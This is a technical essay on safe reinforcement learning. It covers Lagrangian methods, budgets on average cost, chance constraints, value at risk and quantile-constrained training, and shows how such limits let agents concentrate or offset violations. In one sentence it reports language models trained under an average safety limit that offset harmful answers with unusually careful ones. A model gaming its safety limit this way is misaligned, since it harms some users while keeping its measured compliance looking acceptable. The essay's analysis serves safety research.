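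Their example is an agent that patrols three places, R0, R1 and R2. From R0 it must go to R1 or R2, and from either of those it can stay or return to R0. It must spend at least a third of its time in R1, at least a third in R2, and as much of the rest as possible in R0. The best policy chooses between the two available moves with equal probability at every step, and spends a third of its time in each place. If fixed rewards replace the requirements, the agent earns 1 for each step in R0, λ₁ for each step in R1 and λ₂ for each step in R2.

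- If λ₁ and λ₂ are both below 1, the agent returns to R0 as often as it can and spends half its time there. The other half is too little to cover both requirements.
- If one of them is above 1 and larger than the other, the agent goes to that place and never leaves.
- If both equal 1, every policy earns the same, including one that stays in R1 forever.

So the agent cannot learn the patrol under any choice of weights. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues address this by including the multipliers in the state that the agent observes. During training, the agent encounters many combinations of multipliers and learns the best behaviour for each. The multipliers keep changing after training, and they track how far behind the agent is. When it has fallen behind on R1, λ₁ rises until the agent goes there and stays for a while.

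They proved that, with probability one, the agent's behaviour then meets every requirement on average over time, and that its reward is close to the best possible when the step size is small. In a test where the agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four different regions, it met all the requirements in each of 100 runs.

This works for a patrol, because an hour missed in R1 can be made up later. For the jobs, it would make the cycle of 2.9, 2.0 and 2.0 permanent. It also requires the agent to keep measuring its costs accurately after training.

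An older solution is to store every policy from training and pick one at random. The average over these policies comes close to the best feasible policy, and most convergence proofs concern this *mixture policy*. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, object that storing the policies takes a lot of memory and that the constraint holds only on average over the random draw. If someone draws one policy from the job cycle and keeps using it, there is a one in three chance that its average cost will stay at 2.9.

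### When a cautious round pays for an unsafe one

The same cancellation affects the measures that researchers use to judge training. Suppose that C_k is the expected cost of the policy in round k. The *weak* violation after K rounds adds up all the differences from the budget, and the *strong* violation adds up only the excesses:

$$\text{weak} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} (C_k - d), \qquad \text{strong} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \max\{0,\ C_k - d\} .$$

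In the job cycle the differences are +0.6, −0.3 and −0.3, so after 3,000 rounds the weak violation is zero and the strong violation is 600. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) point out in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* that an algorithm can have zero weak violation and still be unsafe in every second episode, and that driving too cautiously in one episode doesn't make up for hitting a wall in the one before.

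The difference matters for theory because researchers usually show that an algorithm learns by proving that its total violation grows more slowly than the number of rounds K, for example like √K. Such a bound on the strong measure means that the share of rounds with a violation above any fixed size shrinks to zero, while the same bound on the weak measure could leave half the rounds unsafe forever. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) proved strong guarantees for algorithms that solve a linear program, which is slow for large problems. It proved only weak guarantees for the faster Lagrangian methods and left open whether strong ones were possible.

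Müller and colleagues tested the difference on a small random problem with five states, five actions and five steps per episode, in which high reward tended to come with high cost. The plain Lagrangian method did well on the weak measure but kept violating the constraint throughout the run. A larger learning rate made it oscillate faster, but no learning rate made the swings smaller.

The strong measure compares the budget with the expected cost of a whole policy, so a round under budget cannot offset one over budget. Within a round, though, jobs without cost can still offset costly ones.

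### Guarantees for the final policy

A user normally deploys the final policy of a training run, the *last iterate*. Most of the recent proofs that this policy is close to the best feasible one rely on *regularization*, which adds two small terms of strength τ to the Lagrangian. One term rewards the policy for its entropy, a measure of how random its choices are. With τ = 0.1, the job agent takes the kind B shortcut 95% of the time at a price of 0.9, half the time at a price of 1, and 5% of the time at 1.1. Its cost now changes smoothly with the price, and a price of about 1.02 makes it take the shortcut on exactly a third of these jobs.

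The other term shrinks the price slightly in each round, which damps it:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\{0,\ (1-\eta\tau)\,\lambda + \eta\,(\hat C - d)\} .$$

With a step size of 0.1, the job agent now settles instead of cycling, but its average cost ends up slightly above the limit. The multiplier λ stops changing when Ĉ − d = τλ, which puts the average cost at about 2.4. With τ = 0.01 the cost at rest would be 2.31, but the agent then responds so steeply to λ that a step size of 0.1 makes it cycle again. Getting closer to the limit therefore requires smaller steps and longer training, or a training budget set slightly below the real one.

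The proofs quantify this trade-off by bounding the effort needed to bring the final policy within ε of the best reward and within ε of every limit. The last column of the table below shows how many times larger the bound becomes when ε is halved, ignoring logarithmic factors.

| Result | Setting | Effort grows like | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and colleagues | Known environment, updates | 1/ε¹⁰ | 1,024 |
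| Müller and colleagues | Unknown environment, episodes | 1/ε¹⁴ | 16,384 |
| Lu and colleagues | Updates of the policy, no learning from samples | 1/ε³·⁵ | 11 |
| Tran and colleagues | Unknown environment, episodes | 1/ε⁶ | 64 |

The 2024 result was the first for Lagrangian methods of this kind with any number of constraints. It also answered the open question about strong violation, but only barely. The bound grows like K to the power 0.93, so halving the average violation per episode could take more than 10,000 times as many episodes. In simulation, Müller and colleagues found that the settings from their proof took many episodes to show a benefit, while settings chosen by trial did better than the bound suggests. Lu and colleagues later removed the assumption, needed in many earlier proofs, that episodes may start in any state. In their test, which had two actions and one constraint, a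 standard Lagrangian method oscillated while theirs settled on the best feasible policy.

*Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (Tran, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) obtained its improvement largely by allowing a larger τ for the same accuracy. It also moved beyond small tables of states to problems in which a limited set of features describes states and actions. Its bound may still be loose, since no algorithm can do better than 1/ε².

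Strong violation can also shrink much faster than the 2024 bound suggests. *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2024) gives a bound that grows as √K over K episodes, so halving the average violation takes four times as many episodes. The method sets the Lagrange multiplier to zero when an optimistic estimate indicates that the policy meets the limit, and otherwise to a fixed value so high that no policy can gain by violating the limit. To choose that value, the designer must know how far inside the limit the safest policy stays.

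*Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Müller, Ramponi and colleagues, 2023) had already reached √K with a method that adds an extra penalty for exceeding the limit. The method has to start from a policy known to be strictly safe, such as driving a race car very slowly within the track, and repeats it until it has learned enough about the environment. Without some prior knowledge of this kind, no method can avoid violations altogether, because an agent cannot know that an action is unsafe before anyone has tried it.

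These proofs cover finite sets of actions and policies that are tables or simple functions of known features. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* extends last-iterate convergence to continuous actions, replacing the entropy term with a penalty on large actions, but it assumes that an action's long-run value is concave in that action. Tran and colleagues leave neural networks to future work, and engineers who train neural network agents still rely on PID control and similar corrections. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which calculates each new Lagrange multiplier from a fixed batch of recent experience, still describes oscillation near the constraint boundary as common.

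## Which violations does a budget on average cost allow?

An agent can keep its average cost exactly at the budget in many ways, such as by causing a little cost in every case or a lot in a few. A budget on the average allows all of them, so the agent picks the one that earns the most reward, which means causing cost where it gains the most reward per unit of cost.

Brown (2011), in *Neyman-Pearson Part 1*, asks students to buy as many calories as possible with $5. Crackers cost $1 for 60 calories, a candy bar $2 for 200, potato chips $2 for 160 and a bag of nuts $3 for 270. Candy gives 100 calories per dollar, nuts 90, chips 80 and crackers 60, so the shopper buys the candy bar and the nuts for $5 and gets 470 calories. If the store has a second candy bar, the shopper buys both and spends the remaining $1 on a third of the nuts, for 490 calories, but the best purchase of whole items still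 gives 470.

This is the *fractional knapsack problem*, in which the items can be divided. The rule of buying in order of value per dollar goes back to Dantzig's *Discrete-Variable Extremum Problems* (1957).

### Reward per unit of cost

For an agent, the items are shortcuts. Suppose that jobs of kind i make up a share p_i of all jobs, that their shortcut has reward r_i and cost c_i, and that the safe way has reward 0 and cost 0. If the agent takes the shortcut on a fraction x_i of these jobs, its problem is

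$$\max_{0 \le x_i \le 1}\ \sum_i p_i r_i x_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i p_i c_i x_i \le d .$$

Taking the shortcut on every job of kind i uses p_i c_i of the budget and adds p_i r_i to the average reward. The share p_i cancels out of the ratio of added reward to budget used, so the shortcut's rank depends only on r_i/c_i. Making a kind of job rarer reduces how much of the budget its shortcut uses but doesn't change the shortcut's rank.

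The best policy takes the shortcuts in order of this ratio until the budget cannot cover the next kind in full, and then takes that shortcut on as many jobs as the budget covers. To see why, consider a policy that sometimes takes a shortcut of kind j while passing up some of kind i, which has the higher ratio. Moving a small amount ε of average cost from j to i leaves the total cost unchanged and raises the average reward by

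$$\varepsilon\left(\frac{r_i}{c_i} - \frac{r_j}{c_j}\right) > 0 ,$$

so the policy was not the best.

If the budget runs out partway through kind k, a small increase would allow more shortcuts of kind k and add r_k/c_k reward per unit of budget. The multiplier λ is defined as this rate, so it equals the cut-off ratio. The agent always takes shortcuts with a ratio above λ, never takes those with a ratio below it, and randomizes only where the ratio equals λ. Lagrangian training applies the same test, r − λc > 0, so the set of accepted shortcuts changes whenever λ swings.

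### The jobs with a budget of 2.3

In the job example, the order is C, B, A:

| Kind of job | Reward per unit of cost | Average cost if always taken | What the best policy does | Budget used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, ordinary shortcut | 40/20 = 2 | 2.0 | Takes it on every job | 2.0 |
| B | 3/3 = 1 | 0.9 | Takes it on one job in three | 0.3 |
| A | 1/2 | 1.2 | Never takes it | 0 |

The average reward is 4.0 + 0.3 = 4.3, and λ is 1, the ratio of kind B. Of all jobs, 80% have no cost, 10% have a cost of 3, and 10%, the kind C jobs, have a cost of 20. The kind C jobs account for 87% of the total cost, and each has a cost of almost nine times the budget.

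The agent still doesn't take the harsher shortcut on kind C. The harsher shortcut would replace the ordinary one, adding 180 cost for 1 more reward. That is 1/180 of reward per unit of cost, far below the cut-off of 1. At a price of 1, the safe way scores 0, the ordinary shortcut scores 40 − 20 = 20, and the harsher one scores 41 − 200 = −159. The harsher shortcut would have to earn a reward of more than 220 for the agent to choose it at this price.

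A budget on average cost therefore discourages severe violations in proportion to their cost. One job with a cost of 200 uses as much of the budget as ten jobs with a cost of 20. If a designer thinks the single job is worse than the ten, the cost has to reflect that. For example, squaring every cost raises the cost of an ordinary shortcut to 400 on kind C, 9 on kind B and 4 on kind A. The ratios are then 0.1 for C, 0.33 for B and 0.25 for A, which moves C from first place to last.

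### One budget, three patterns of harm

The knapsack argument shows that violations gather where they earn the most reward per unit of cost. It doesn't show that they gather in severe cases, which happens only if severe violations have the highest ratios. Changing the rewards on kind C while keeping every cost and the budget of 2.3 gives quite different results:

| Rewards on kind C (ordinary, harsher) | Jobs with cost 0 | Cost 2 or 3 | Cost 20 | Cost 200 | λ |
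|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 and 41 (the job example) | 80% | 10% | 10% | none | 1 |
| 4 and 5 | 9% | 90% | 1% | none | 0.2 |
| 40 and 450 | 98.85% | none | none | 1.15% | 2.25 |

With rewards of 4 and 5, kind C ranks last. The agent takes every shortcut on kinds A and B, which uses 2.1 of the budget, and takes them on one kind C job in ten with the remaining 0.2. Harm is then common but mostly mild, with 99% of jobs costing 3 or less.

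If the harsher shortcut earns 450, its ratio is 450/200 = 2.25, the highest. The agent then spends its whole budget on that shortcut, taking it on 11.5% of kind C jobs and doing everything else the safe way. Of the three agents, this one has the fewest costly jobs, but its costly jobs are the worst. A report that gave only its average cost, or only its share of cost-free jobs, would make it look at least as safe as the others.

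If no cost is negative, a budget on the average still limits how common severe cases can be. If a share q of jobs costs at least x, those jobs contribute at least qx to the average, so q is at most d/x by Markov's inequality. With a budget of 2.3, at most 11.5% of jobs can cost 20 or more, and at most 1.15% can cost 200. The agent in the last row reaches the 1.15% limit exactly.

Whether severe violations pay best in a real task depends on the task, and only measurement can settle it.

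### The same rule in statistics

Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson solved a problem of the same form in 1933. They wanted the test that detects a real effect most often while keeping the probability of a false alarm below a fixed limit. Suppose a scan can come out high, medium or low:

| Result | Among healthy people | Among ill people | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 2% | 50% | 25 |
| Medium | 10% | 30% | 3 |
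| Low | 88% | 20% | 0.23 |

If doctors may raise a false alarm for at most 5% of healthy people, they should flag every high result, which uses 2 percentage points of the limit, and a random 30% of the medium results, which uses the other 3. This detects 50% + 9% = 59% of ill people. The false alarms are the cost, the detections are the reward, and the cut-off ratio of 3 is λ, so allowing false alarms for another 1% of healthy people would detect another 3% of ill people. By the *Neyman-Pearson lemma*, no other test within the limit detects more. Brown uses the shopping problem to teach the lemma.

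The correspondence is close but not complete, because the reward and the cost in the test are probabilities under two different assumptions about the patient, while an ordinary CMDP computes both under one model of the world. *Constrained Markov decision processes for response-adaptive procedures in clinical trials* (Baas, Braaksma and Boucherie, 2024) modifies the CMDP so that each constraint can have its own probability model. Its procedure assigns each new patient to one of two treatments based on the results so far, maximizing the expected number of successes while limiting the probability of finding a difference between equally good treatments.

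Their limit on false findings can itself be an average over the treatments' possible success rates. The procedure may then exceed the limit at some success rates as long as it stays far enough below it at others, which is the same freedom the job agent has.

### Agents that make many decisions

When an episode has many steps, an action's reward and cost include everything that follows from it. Let Q_r(s, a) be the expected total reward of taking action a in state s and following the best constrained policy afterwards, and let Q_c(s, a) be the expected total cost. In each state, the best policy uses only actions that maximize Q_r − λQ_c. It therefore prefers a risky action b to a cautious action a with a lower long-run cost if

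$$\frac{Q_r(s,b) - Q_r(s,a)}{Q_c(s,b) - Q_c(s,a)} > \lambda .$$

This is the knapsack test with long-run amounts, and the same λ applies in every state. One λ per constraint is enough because the duality gap is zero, as Paternain and colleagues proved.

A discounted budget favours violations whose cost comes later than their reward. With γ = 0.99, a cost that arrives 100 steps later counts for 37% of its size. If the shortcut on kind A had its reward now and its cost of 2 a hundred steps later, the discounted cost would be about 0.73 and the ratio of reward to cost about 1.37, so it would rank ahead of kind B.

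The job agent randomizes on just one kind of job. As noted earlier, an agent that makes many decisions also needs to randomize in no more states than it has constraints. Zadorojniy and Shwartz (2005), in *Robustness of policies in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, give the exact form from Altman's book. With K constraints, there is an optimal policy π* for which

$$\sum_{s} \big(\text{number of actions that } \pi^* \text{ uses in state } s \;-\; 1\big) \le K .$$

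If a problem has finitely many states and actions, discounted reward and cost, a fixed distribution of starting states, and at least one feasible policy, then it has an optimal policy of a simple form. With one constraint, this policy takes a single fixed action in every state except at most one, where it chooses randomly between two.

The proof counts the equations in the linear program for the agent's frequencies, which has one for each state and one for each constraint. At a corner, at most as many variables are positive as there are equations. So with S states and K constraints, at most S + K state-action pairs have a positive frequency. Every state that the agent visits needs at least one such pair, which leaves at most K extra. In the job example, three kinds of job and one budget allow four pairs, and the best policy uses all four: the ordinary shortcut on C, the shortcut on B, the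 safe way on B and the safe way on A.

The bound limits the number of states in which the agent randomizes, so an agent with a single constraint may still take the costly action every time in any number of states. The bound also does not hold for every optimal policy. If the shortcut on kind A earned 2 instead of 1, it would tie with the one on kind B, and the agent could split the last 0.3 of its budget between them in any proportion.

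Zadorojniy and Shwartz also show that with one constraint, when the budget moves within a certain range, the policy can stay optimal by changing only its probabilities in the one randomized state. For the jobs, this range is 2.0 to 2.9. With a budget d in that range, the agent takes the shortcut on a fraction (d − 2.0)/0.9 of kind B jobs and changes nothing else. Tightening the budget from 2.9 to 2.0 therefore removes all the shortcuts that cost 3 and none of those that cost 20.

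*Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (Ross, 1989) proves the bound for long-run averages. It assumes finitely many states and actions, and a single set of states to which the process keeps returning under any fixed deterministic policy. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* (Feinberg and Shwartz, 1996) proves the bound for discounted problems with a countable, possibly infinite set of states. Baas and colleagues use a version for trials with a fixed number of patients.

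An agent that randomizes in only one state may still randomize many times, because it can return to that state. Feinberg and Shwartz therefore constructed another kind of optimal policy, in which the total number of actions added by randomization over the whole run is at most the number of constraints. Its rule has to change over time during an early phase. For one constraint, Ross found a solution without randomness, a round-robin rule that alternates in a fixed pattern. Wei, Li and Yang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*, instead draw one deterministic policy at the start and follow it forever. With one constraint, the best such mixture needs at most two policies.

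These methods can have the same average cost and still distribute it very differently over episodes. Suppose a robot passes a certain doorway 30 times per episode, that cutting the corner there has a cost of 1, and that the best policy cuts it a third of the time:

- If the robot randomizes at each pass, most episodes have a cost between 5 and 15.
- If it cuts the corner on every third pass, every episode has a cost of 10.
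- If it draws one of two fixed policies at the start of each episode, a third of the episodes have a cost of 30 and the rest have none.

The average cost is 10 in each case, so a budget of 10 allows all three. Here the harm is concentrated in a third of the episodes, even though the violations all earn the same reward.

### When very safe cases pay for unsafe ones

If the safest possible case has a cost of zero, as assumed so far, each such case leaves d of the budget for costlier ones, and no case can leave more. If costs can be negative, an especially safe case leaves more than d, which the agent can use elsewhere.

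Suppose the cost measure gives kind A jobs −1 instead of 0 when the agent does them the safe way. The agent does these jobs just as before, but they now contribute −0.6 to the average. Taking the shortcut on every kind B and kind C job contributes 2.9, so the total is exactly the budget of 2.3. The best policy therefore takes the shortcut on all kind B jobs instead of a third of them, and the share of jobs with a cost of 3 rises from 10% to 30%.

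The example with left and right states in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* works the same way. The agent can sometimes move from the left only because episodes that start on the right earn a credit.

Credits also weaken the ceiling on severe cases. If the lowest possible cost is −m, then adding m to every cost and to the budget makes all costs nonnegative, and Markov's inequality gives

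$$q \le \frac{d + m}{x + m} .$$

With a budget of 2.3, at most 1.15% of jobs can cost 200 when m is 0, but up to 14% can when m is 30. Whether the agent uses this allowance for severe cases depends, as before, on the ratios of reward to cost.

Offsetting is reasonable for some quantities, such as net energy use, where a unit recharged replaces a unit used. But an unusually careful answer to one person doesn't undo a harmful answer to another, and researchers have found language models trained under an average safety limit offsetting harmful answers this way. The theory of constrained agents doesn't rule this out, because the proof by Paternain and colleagues also covers negative costs.

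A designer can remove the credits by counting every negative cost as zero. In the jobs example, this restores the earlier solution, which uses the shortcut on a third of kind B jobs. However, jobs with zero cost still lower the average, which allows other jobs to have higher costs, and each kind C job still has a cost of 20.

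## Does a limit on the probability of violation prevent severe ones?

Some failures are all-or-nothing. A network either delivers a packet of data or loses it, and its designer wants to control how often it loses one. A budget on average cost doesn't do this well. *Quantile Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Cho and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car with two roads to its goal. The first road has a lower average cost but a longer tail of trips with very high costs, so a tight enough budget on the average favours it. If any cost above 10 is a catastrophe, the second road is safer.

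A *chance constraint* limits the frequency of violations directly:

$$\Pr_{\pi}(C > d) \le \alpha .$$

A chance constraint allows cost to exceed the threshold d with probability at most α. Charnes and Cooper brought such constraints into mathematical optimization in *Chance-Constrained Programming* (1959). They apply to individual cases, for example by requiring that at most 5% of jobs cost more than 5. This differs from having 95% statistical confidence that the average job costs less than 5, which doesn't restrict how costs vary around the average.

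In finance, the same limit usually takes the form of a cap on *value at risk* (VaR), the smallest number that cost exceeds with probability at most α. For α = 5%, VaR is the 95th percentile of cost. If cost exceeds d with probability at most α, then VaR is at most d, because VaR is the smallest such number. Conversely, if VaR is at most d, then cost is no more likely to exceed d than to exceed VaR, so it exceeds d with probability at most α. Capping VaR at d therefore permits the same policies as limiting the probability that cost exceeds d to α.

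### One step or a whole episode

When episodes are long, the designer has to decide whether the limit applies to each step or to the whole episode. Suppose a robot takes 1,000 steps per episode, with a 0.1% chance of a collision at each step. If collisions at different steps are independent, 63% of episodes contain at least one. If every episode has a collision at all 1,000 steps or at none, only 0.1% of episodes contain any. To ensure that at most 5% of episodes contain a collision without knowing how collisions cluster, the designer has to keep the sum of the step probabilities to 5%, an average of 0.005% per step.

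Jung and colleagues limit the probability that an episode's total cost exceeds a threshold. For the running robots, the threshold is 25 costly steps, so an episode with 26 costly steps and one with 1,000 each count as one violation. The best action also depends on how much cost the episode already contains. After 25 costly steps, one more makes the episode a violation. Once that happens, further costly steps don't count against the limit, so the robot's best policy for the rest of the episode is the one it would follow without any limit. An exact solution therefore needs the running total of cost as part of the state.

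### The job agent under a chance constraint

A chance constraint is also a budget on the average of a different cost, which is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, because that average is the probability of violation. Once the state includes the running total of the original cost, the earlier results about budgets apply. The agent normally uses up the whole permitted probability, and it uses it where a violation adds the most reward.

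Suppose that at most 5% of jobs may cost more than 5. The shortcuts on kinds A and B cost 2 and 3, so this limit doesn't restrict them and the agent always takes them. Both shortcuts on kind C cost more than 5, and taking either counts as one violation. The agent takes the harsher one because it earns 41, while the ordinary one earns 40. It does so on 5% of all jobs, which is half of kind C, and does the other half the safe way. Its average reward is 0.6 + 0.9 + 0.05 × 41 = 3.55, and its average cost is 1.2 + 0.9 + 0.05 × 200 = 12.1.

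With the ordinary shortcut on the same jobs, the agent would earn 3.50 at an average cost of 3.1. Choosing the harsher shortcut adds 9 to the average cost for 0.05 more reward, and the agent chooses it because the constraint ignores any further cost once a job counts as a violation. It would still do so if the harsher shortcut cost two million instead of 200.

| Limit | Average reward | Average cost | Jobs above 5 | Value at risk (5%) | Highest cost |
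|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6 | 22.1 | 10% | 200 | 200 |
| Average cost at most 2.3 | 4.3 | 2.3 | 10% | 20 | 20 |
| At most 5% of jobs above 5 | 3.55 | 12.1 | 5% | 3 | 200 |

The agent with the chance constraint has the fewest jobs above 5 and the lowest value at risk, but it earns less than the agent with the average budget and has five times the average cost. Its value at risk is 3 rather than 5 because no job costs between 3 and 200. Its policy reaches the limit on the probability but stays below the limit on the quantile.

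The chance constraint still helps here, since without it the agent would take the harsher shortcut on all kind C jobs. When each job is a separate decision, as here, such a limit cannot make any job worse, because the agent either stays under the threshold or does what it would have done without a limit. This no longer holds when jobs draw on a shared resource.

### Investors who leave the worst states uninsured

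*Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management* (Basak and Shapiro, 2001) studies an investor for whom that resource is money. The investor trades a bond and stocks up to a fixed horizon and maximizes the expected utility of final wealth, where each extra unit of wealth adds less utility than the one before. The probability that final wealth falls below a floor F must be at most α. The market is complete, so the investor can choose a separate amount of wealth for every state the economy might be in at the horizon. The price of one unit of wealth in a given state, divided by that state's probability, is ξ. It is high in states with low output and low share prices, because wealth is scarce there.

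Without a limit, the investor chooses wealth so that marginal utility equals yξ, where y is the multiplier on the investor's money. Let I(yξ) be the wealth that meets this condition. With the limit, the best final wealth is

$$W = \begin{cases} I(y\xi) & \text{in good states, where } \xi < \xi_1 \\ F & \text{in intermediate states, where } \xi_1 \le \xi < \xi_2 \\ I(y\xi) & \text{in the worst states, where } \xi \ge \xi_2 . \end{cases}$$

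The worst states have a total probability of exactly α. In Basak and Shapiro's standard example, the investor has logarithmic utility, starting wealth of 1, a floor of 0.9, a horizon of one year and α = 1%, which puts the cut-offs at 0.99 and 2.23. The table gives rounded final wealth in one state of each type, and the last column is for an investor who must stay above the floor in every state.

| State at the horizon | Probability | Price ξ in the example | No limit | 1% limit | Floor everywhere |
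|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 62% | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Intermediate | 37% | 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Worst | 1% | 2.5 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.90 |

Raising wealth to the floor reduces the probability of violation by the same amount in any two equally likely states, but it costs most in the worst states, where wealth is furthest below the floor and each unit of wealth is most expensive. So the investor insures the cheaper states and leaves the most expensive 1% uninsured. The set of uninsured states depends only on α and the distribution of prices, not on the investor's preferences or starting wealth.

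The investor also pays for the insurance for the intermediate states out of the same starting wealth, which leaves less for all the others. In the worst states, the investor therefore has about 11% less than an investor without a limit. The investor has 0.90 at a price just below 2.23 and 0.40 at a price just above it, while an investor without a limit would have about 0.45 at both prices. Basak and Shapiro prove that the expected loss in the worst states is at least as large with the limit as without it, assuming constant relative risk aversion, a constant interest rate and a constant reward for risk.

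The limit also changes how the investor trades before the horizon. Halfway through the year, when the price is near the upper cut-off, the investor holds more stock than an unregulated one would. A recovery could still bring wealth up to the floor, and if there is no recovery, the limit doesn't restrict how far below the floor wealth ends.

Basak and Shapiro propose to limit the expected loss instead:

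$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,\xi\,\max(F - W,\,0)\,\big] \le \varepsilon .$$

Here ε caps the present value of all shortfalls below the floor. Under this rule, the investor still lets wealth fall below the floor in the worst states, but partly insures against them and so ends up with more in those states than an unregulated investor. The investor never holds more stock than an unregulated investor would.

Basak and Shapiro compared a VaR limit with a limit on expected loss for a range of horizons, caps and attitudes to risk. Losses in the worst states were often two to ten times as large under the VaR limit, though this ratio depends on how tight a cap they chose. The VaR investor's losses were only 1% to 10% larger than those of an investor with no limit. The evidence that a chance constraint fails to prevent severe losses is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it makes them worse.

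A rule of the second type works on the job agent too. Suppose that the average excess over 5 may be at most 0.75. An ordinary shortcut on kind C exceeds 5 by 15 and the harsher one by 195. The agent takes all the shortcuts on A and B and the ordinary one on 5% of jobs, for a reward of 3.50 and an average cost of 3.1. Compared with the chance constraint, it gives up 0.05 of reward, and no job costs 200. (CVaR also takes the size of the worst costs into account.)

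### Replies and extensions

Berkelaar, Cumperayot and Kouwenberg, in *The effect of VaR-based risk management on asset prices* (2002), accept this account of the single investor and ask what happens to the stock market when half of investors face such a limit. They find that the limit usually makes share prices less volatile and losses of up to 25% a year less likely, as regulators hope.

The exceptions are extreme losses. With α = 5%, returns worse than −25% become more likely than in a market without regulation, and with α = 1% and a floor at 99% of starting wealth, so do returns below −30%. The tail also grows heavier when investors spend a large share of their wealth along the way, because it is then harder for them to get back to the floor. Berkelaar and colleagues call the behaviour in very bad states gambling and say it may come naturally to people, who in experiments tend to take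 more risk once they are below a reference point.

In the draft paper *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management Using Options*, Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2013) model share prices that can jump suddenly and an investor who can hedge the jumps with options. When investors demand a premium for bearing jump risk, the regulated investor insures states with much higher prices than before and behaves more like someone with a floor in every state. Zhang and colleagues conclude that jump risk alleviates the problem.

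The paper's own numbers support this only in part. When the premium doubles the weight that market prices give to jumps, the upper cut-off moves from 2.23 to 5.98, and the multiplier y rises from 1.12 to 1.34. At the new cut-off, an unregulated investor ends up with about 0.17, and the regulated one, once past it, with about 0.12. The gap is roughly the same in money as before, but it has grown from a tenth to a quarter of the unregulated investor's wealth. The improvement is in the bad states outside the worst 1%. The paper also shows that an investor who ignores the jump premium and keeps the old cut-off leaves more than 1% of states uninsured and so breaks the limit.

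How often the limit is checked may matter more. Basak and Shapiro's investor faces one test, at the horizon. According to Zhang and colleagues, Cuoco, He and Isaenko (2008) found that a VaR limit re-evaluated as conditions change need not have the harmful effect. A plausible reason is that a new limit midyear would force the investor to sell stock just when the single limit makes buying attractive. This finding is hard to reconcile with Basak and Shapiro's report, given without details, that their solution keeps its structure when the limit applies repeatedly. For an agent, the analogous choice is between one limit on the whole episode and limits that are renewed during it.

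### Why the violation count makes a poor training signal

A chance constraint limits the average of a cost that is 1 if an episode contains a violation and 0 otherwise, so Lagrangian training could in principle handle it unchanged. In practice the signal is too sparse. The usual method estimates how a change in the policy would alter the violation probability by averaging over sampled episodes, and every episode without a violation contributes zero.

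If the true violation probability is 2%, an estimate from a batch of 100 episodes typically has an error of 70% of the true probability. At 0.2%, the typical error is more than twice the true probability. At 2%, about one batch in eight contains no violations, and the multiplier then falls as if the policy were perfectly safe. Counting violations also provides no early warning, since an episode that stops just short of the threshold counts the same as one without any cost.

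*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) shows that the relative variance of this estimate grows like 1/(pN), where p is the violation probability and N is the number of episodes, so stricter limits need proportionally more data. Estimates of CVaR have a similar problem because they use only the worst share of episodes.

### Training on the quantile

Quantile-constrained policy optimization (QCPO), developed by Jung and colleagues, limits the probability that an episode's cost exceeds a threshold d to α by requiring the (1 − α)-quantile of that cost to be at most d. It applies the Lagrange multiplier λ to the difference between this quantile and d.

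Quantiles don't add up over steps as averages do. Suppose an episode has two steps, each with an independent 4% chance of a cost of 10. The 95th percentile of cost is 0 for each step, but 7.8% of episodes have at least one costly step, so the 95th percentile for the episode is 10. This makes quantile limits difficult to train with, because the policy gradient theorem, the standard formula for improving a policy from samples, requires an expected sum of per-step amounts.

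Jung and colleagues therefore look for an extra cost per step that makes the expected sum come out close to the quantile:

$$\tilde c(s,a) = \big(w(s,a) - 1\big)\,\big(c(s,a) + \gamma\, q(s')\big) .$$

Here q(s′) is the quantile of future cost from the next state. The weight w(s, a) measures how likely an episode is to end exactly at the quantile after action a, relative to the average over the policy's actions in that state. Actions that lead towards the quantile receive an extra penalty, and the others receive a bonus. The weights change with the policy, so QCPO takes them from the previous policy and keeps each update small. It estimates several quantiles with a neural network and fits a flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, to the highest of them, because few samples fall that far out.

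The theory assumes that the environment is deterministic, so that only the policy's choices are random, and that cost has a smooth distribution near the quantile. The approximation error can grow in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ = 0.99. Jung and colleagues prove that an update improves the Lagrangian score if the estimated gain is large enough to cover this error. They don't prove that the policy meets the limit, either during training or at the end.

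The smoothness assumption fails in the job example. The 95th percentile jumps from 3 to 200 when the agent goes from taking the harsher shortcut on 5.0% of jobs to taking it on 5.1%.

QCPO is not designed to limit the severity of violations, and Jung and colleagues defend this choice. They write that an insurer setting a premium needs the average size of bad outcomes, while a maker of self-driving cars needs a guarantee on the probability of an accident. This is right if one accident is about as bad as another. They also see meeting the target probability exactly as a strength, because the agent then uses all of its allowed probability of violation to earn reward.

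### Bounding the tail from mean and variance

Tangri and Calliess replace the chance constraint with a stricter condition that is easier to estimate. If an episode's cost has mean m below d and variance σ², *Cantelli's inequality* gives

$$\Pr(C \ge d) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + (d-m)^2} .$$

Requiring the right-hand side to be at most α and rearranging gives

$$\Big(\frac{1}{\alpha} - 1\Big)\,\sigma^2 \le (d-m)^2 .$$

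For α = 5%, the mean has to be about 4.4 standard deviations below the threshold. If cost were normally distributed, about 1.6 would be enough. The margin is larger because the bound holds for every distribution with that mean and variance, and no bound that uses only these two numbers can be tighter.

Every episode with any cost contributes to the mean and variance, so the estimates don't deteriorate as α shrinks, provided that costs are common. Training also needs the variance as a sum over steps. If y_t is the cost so far in the episode, then without discounting

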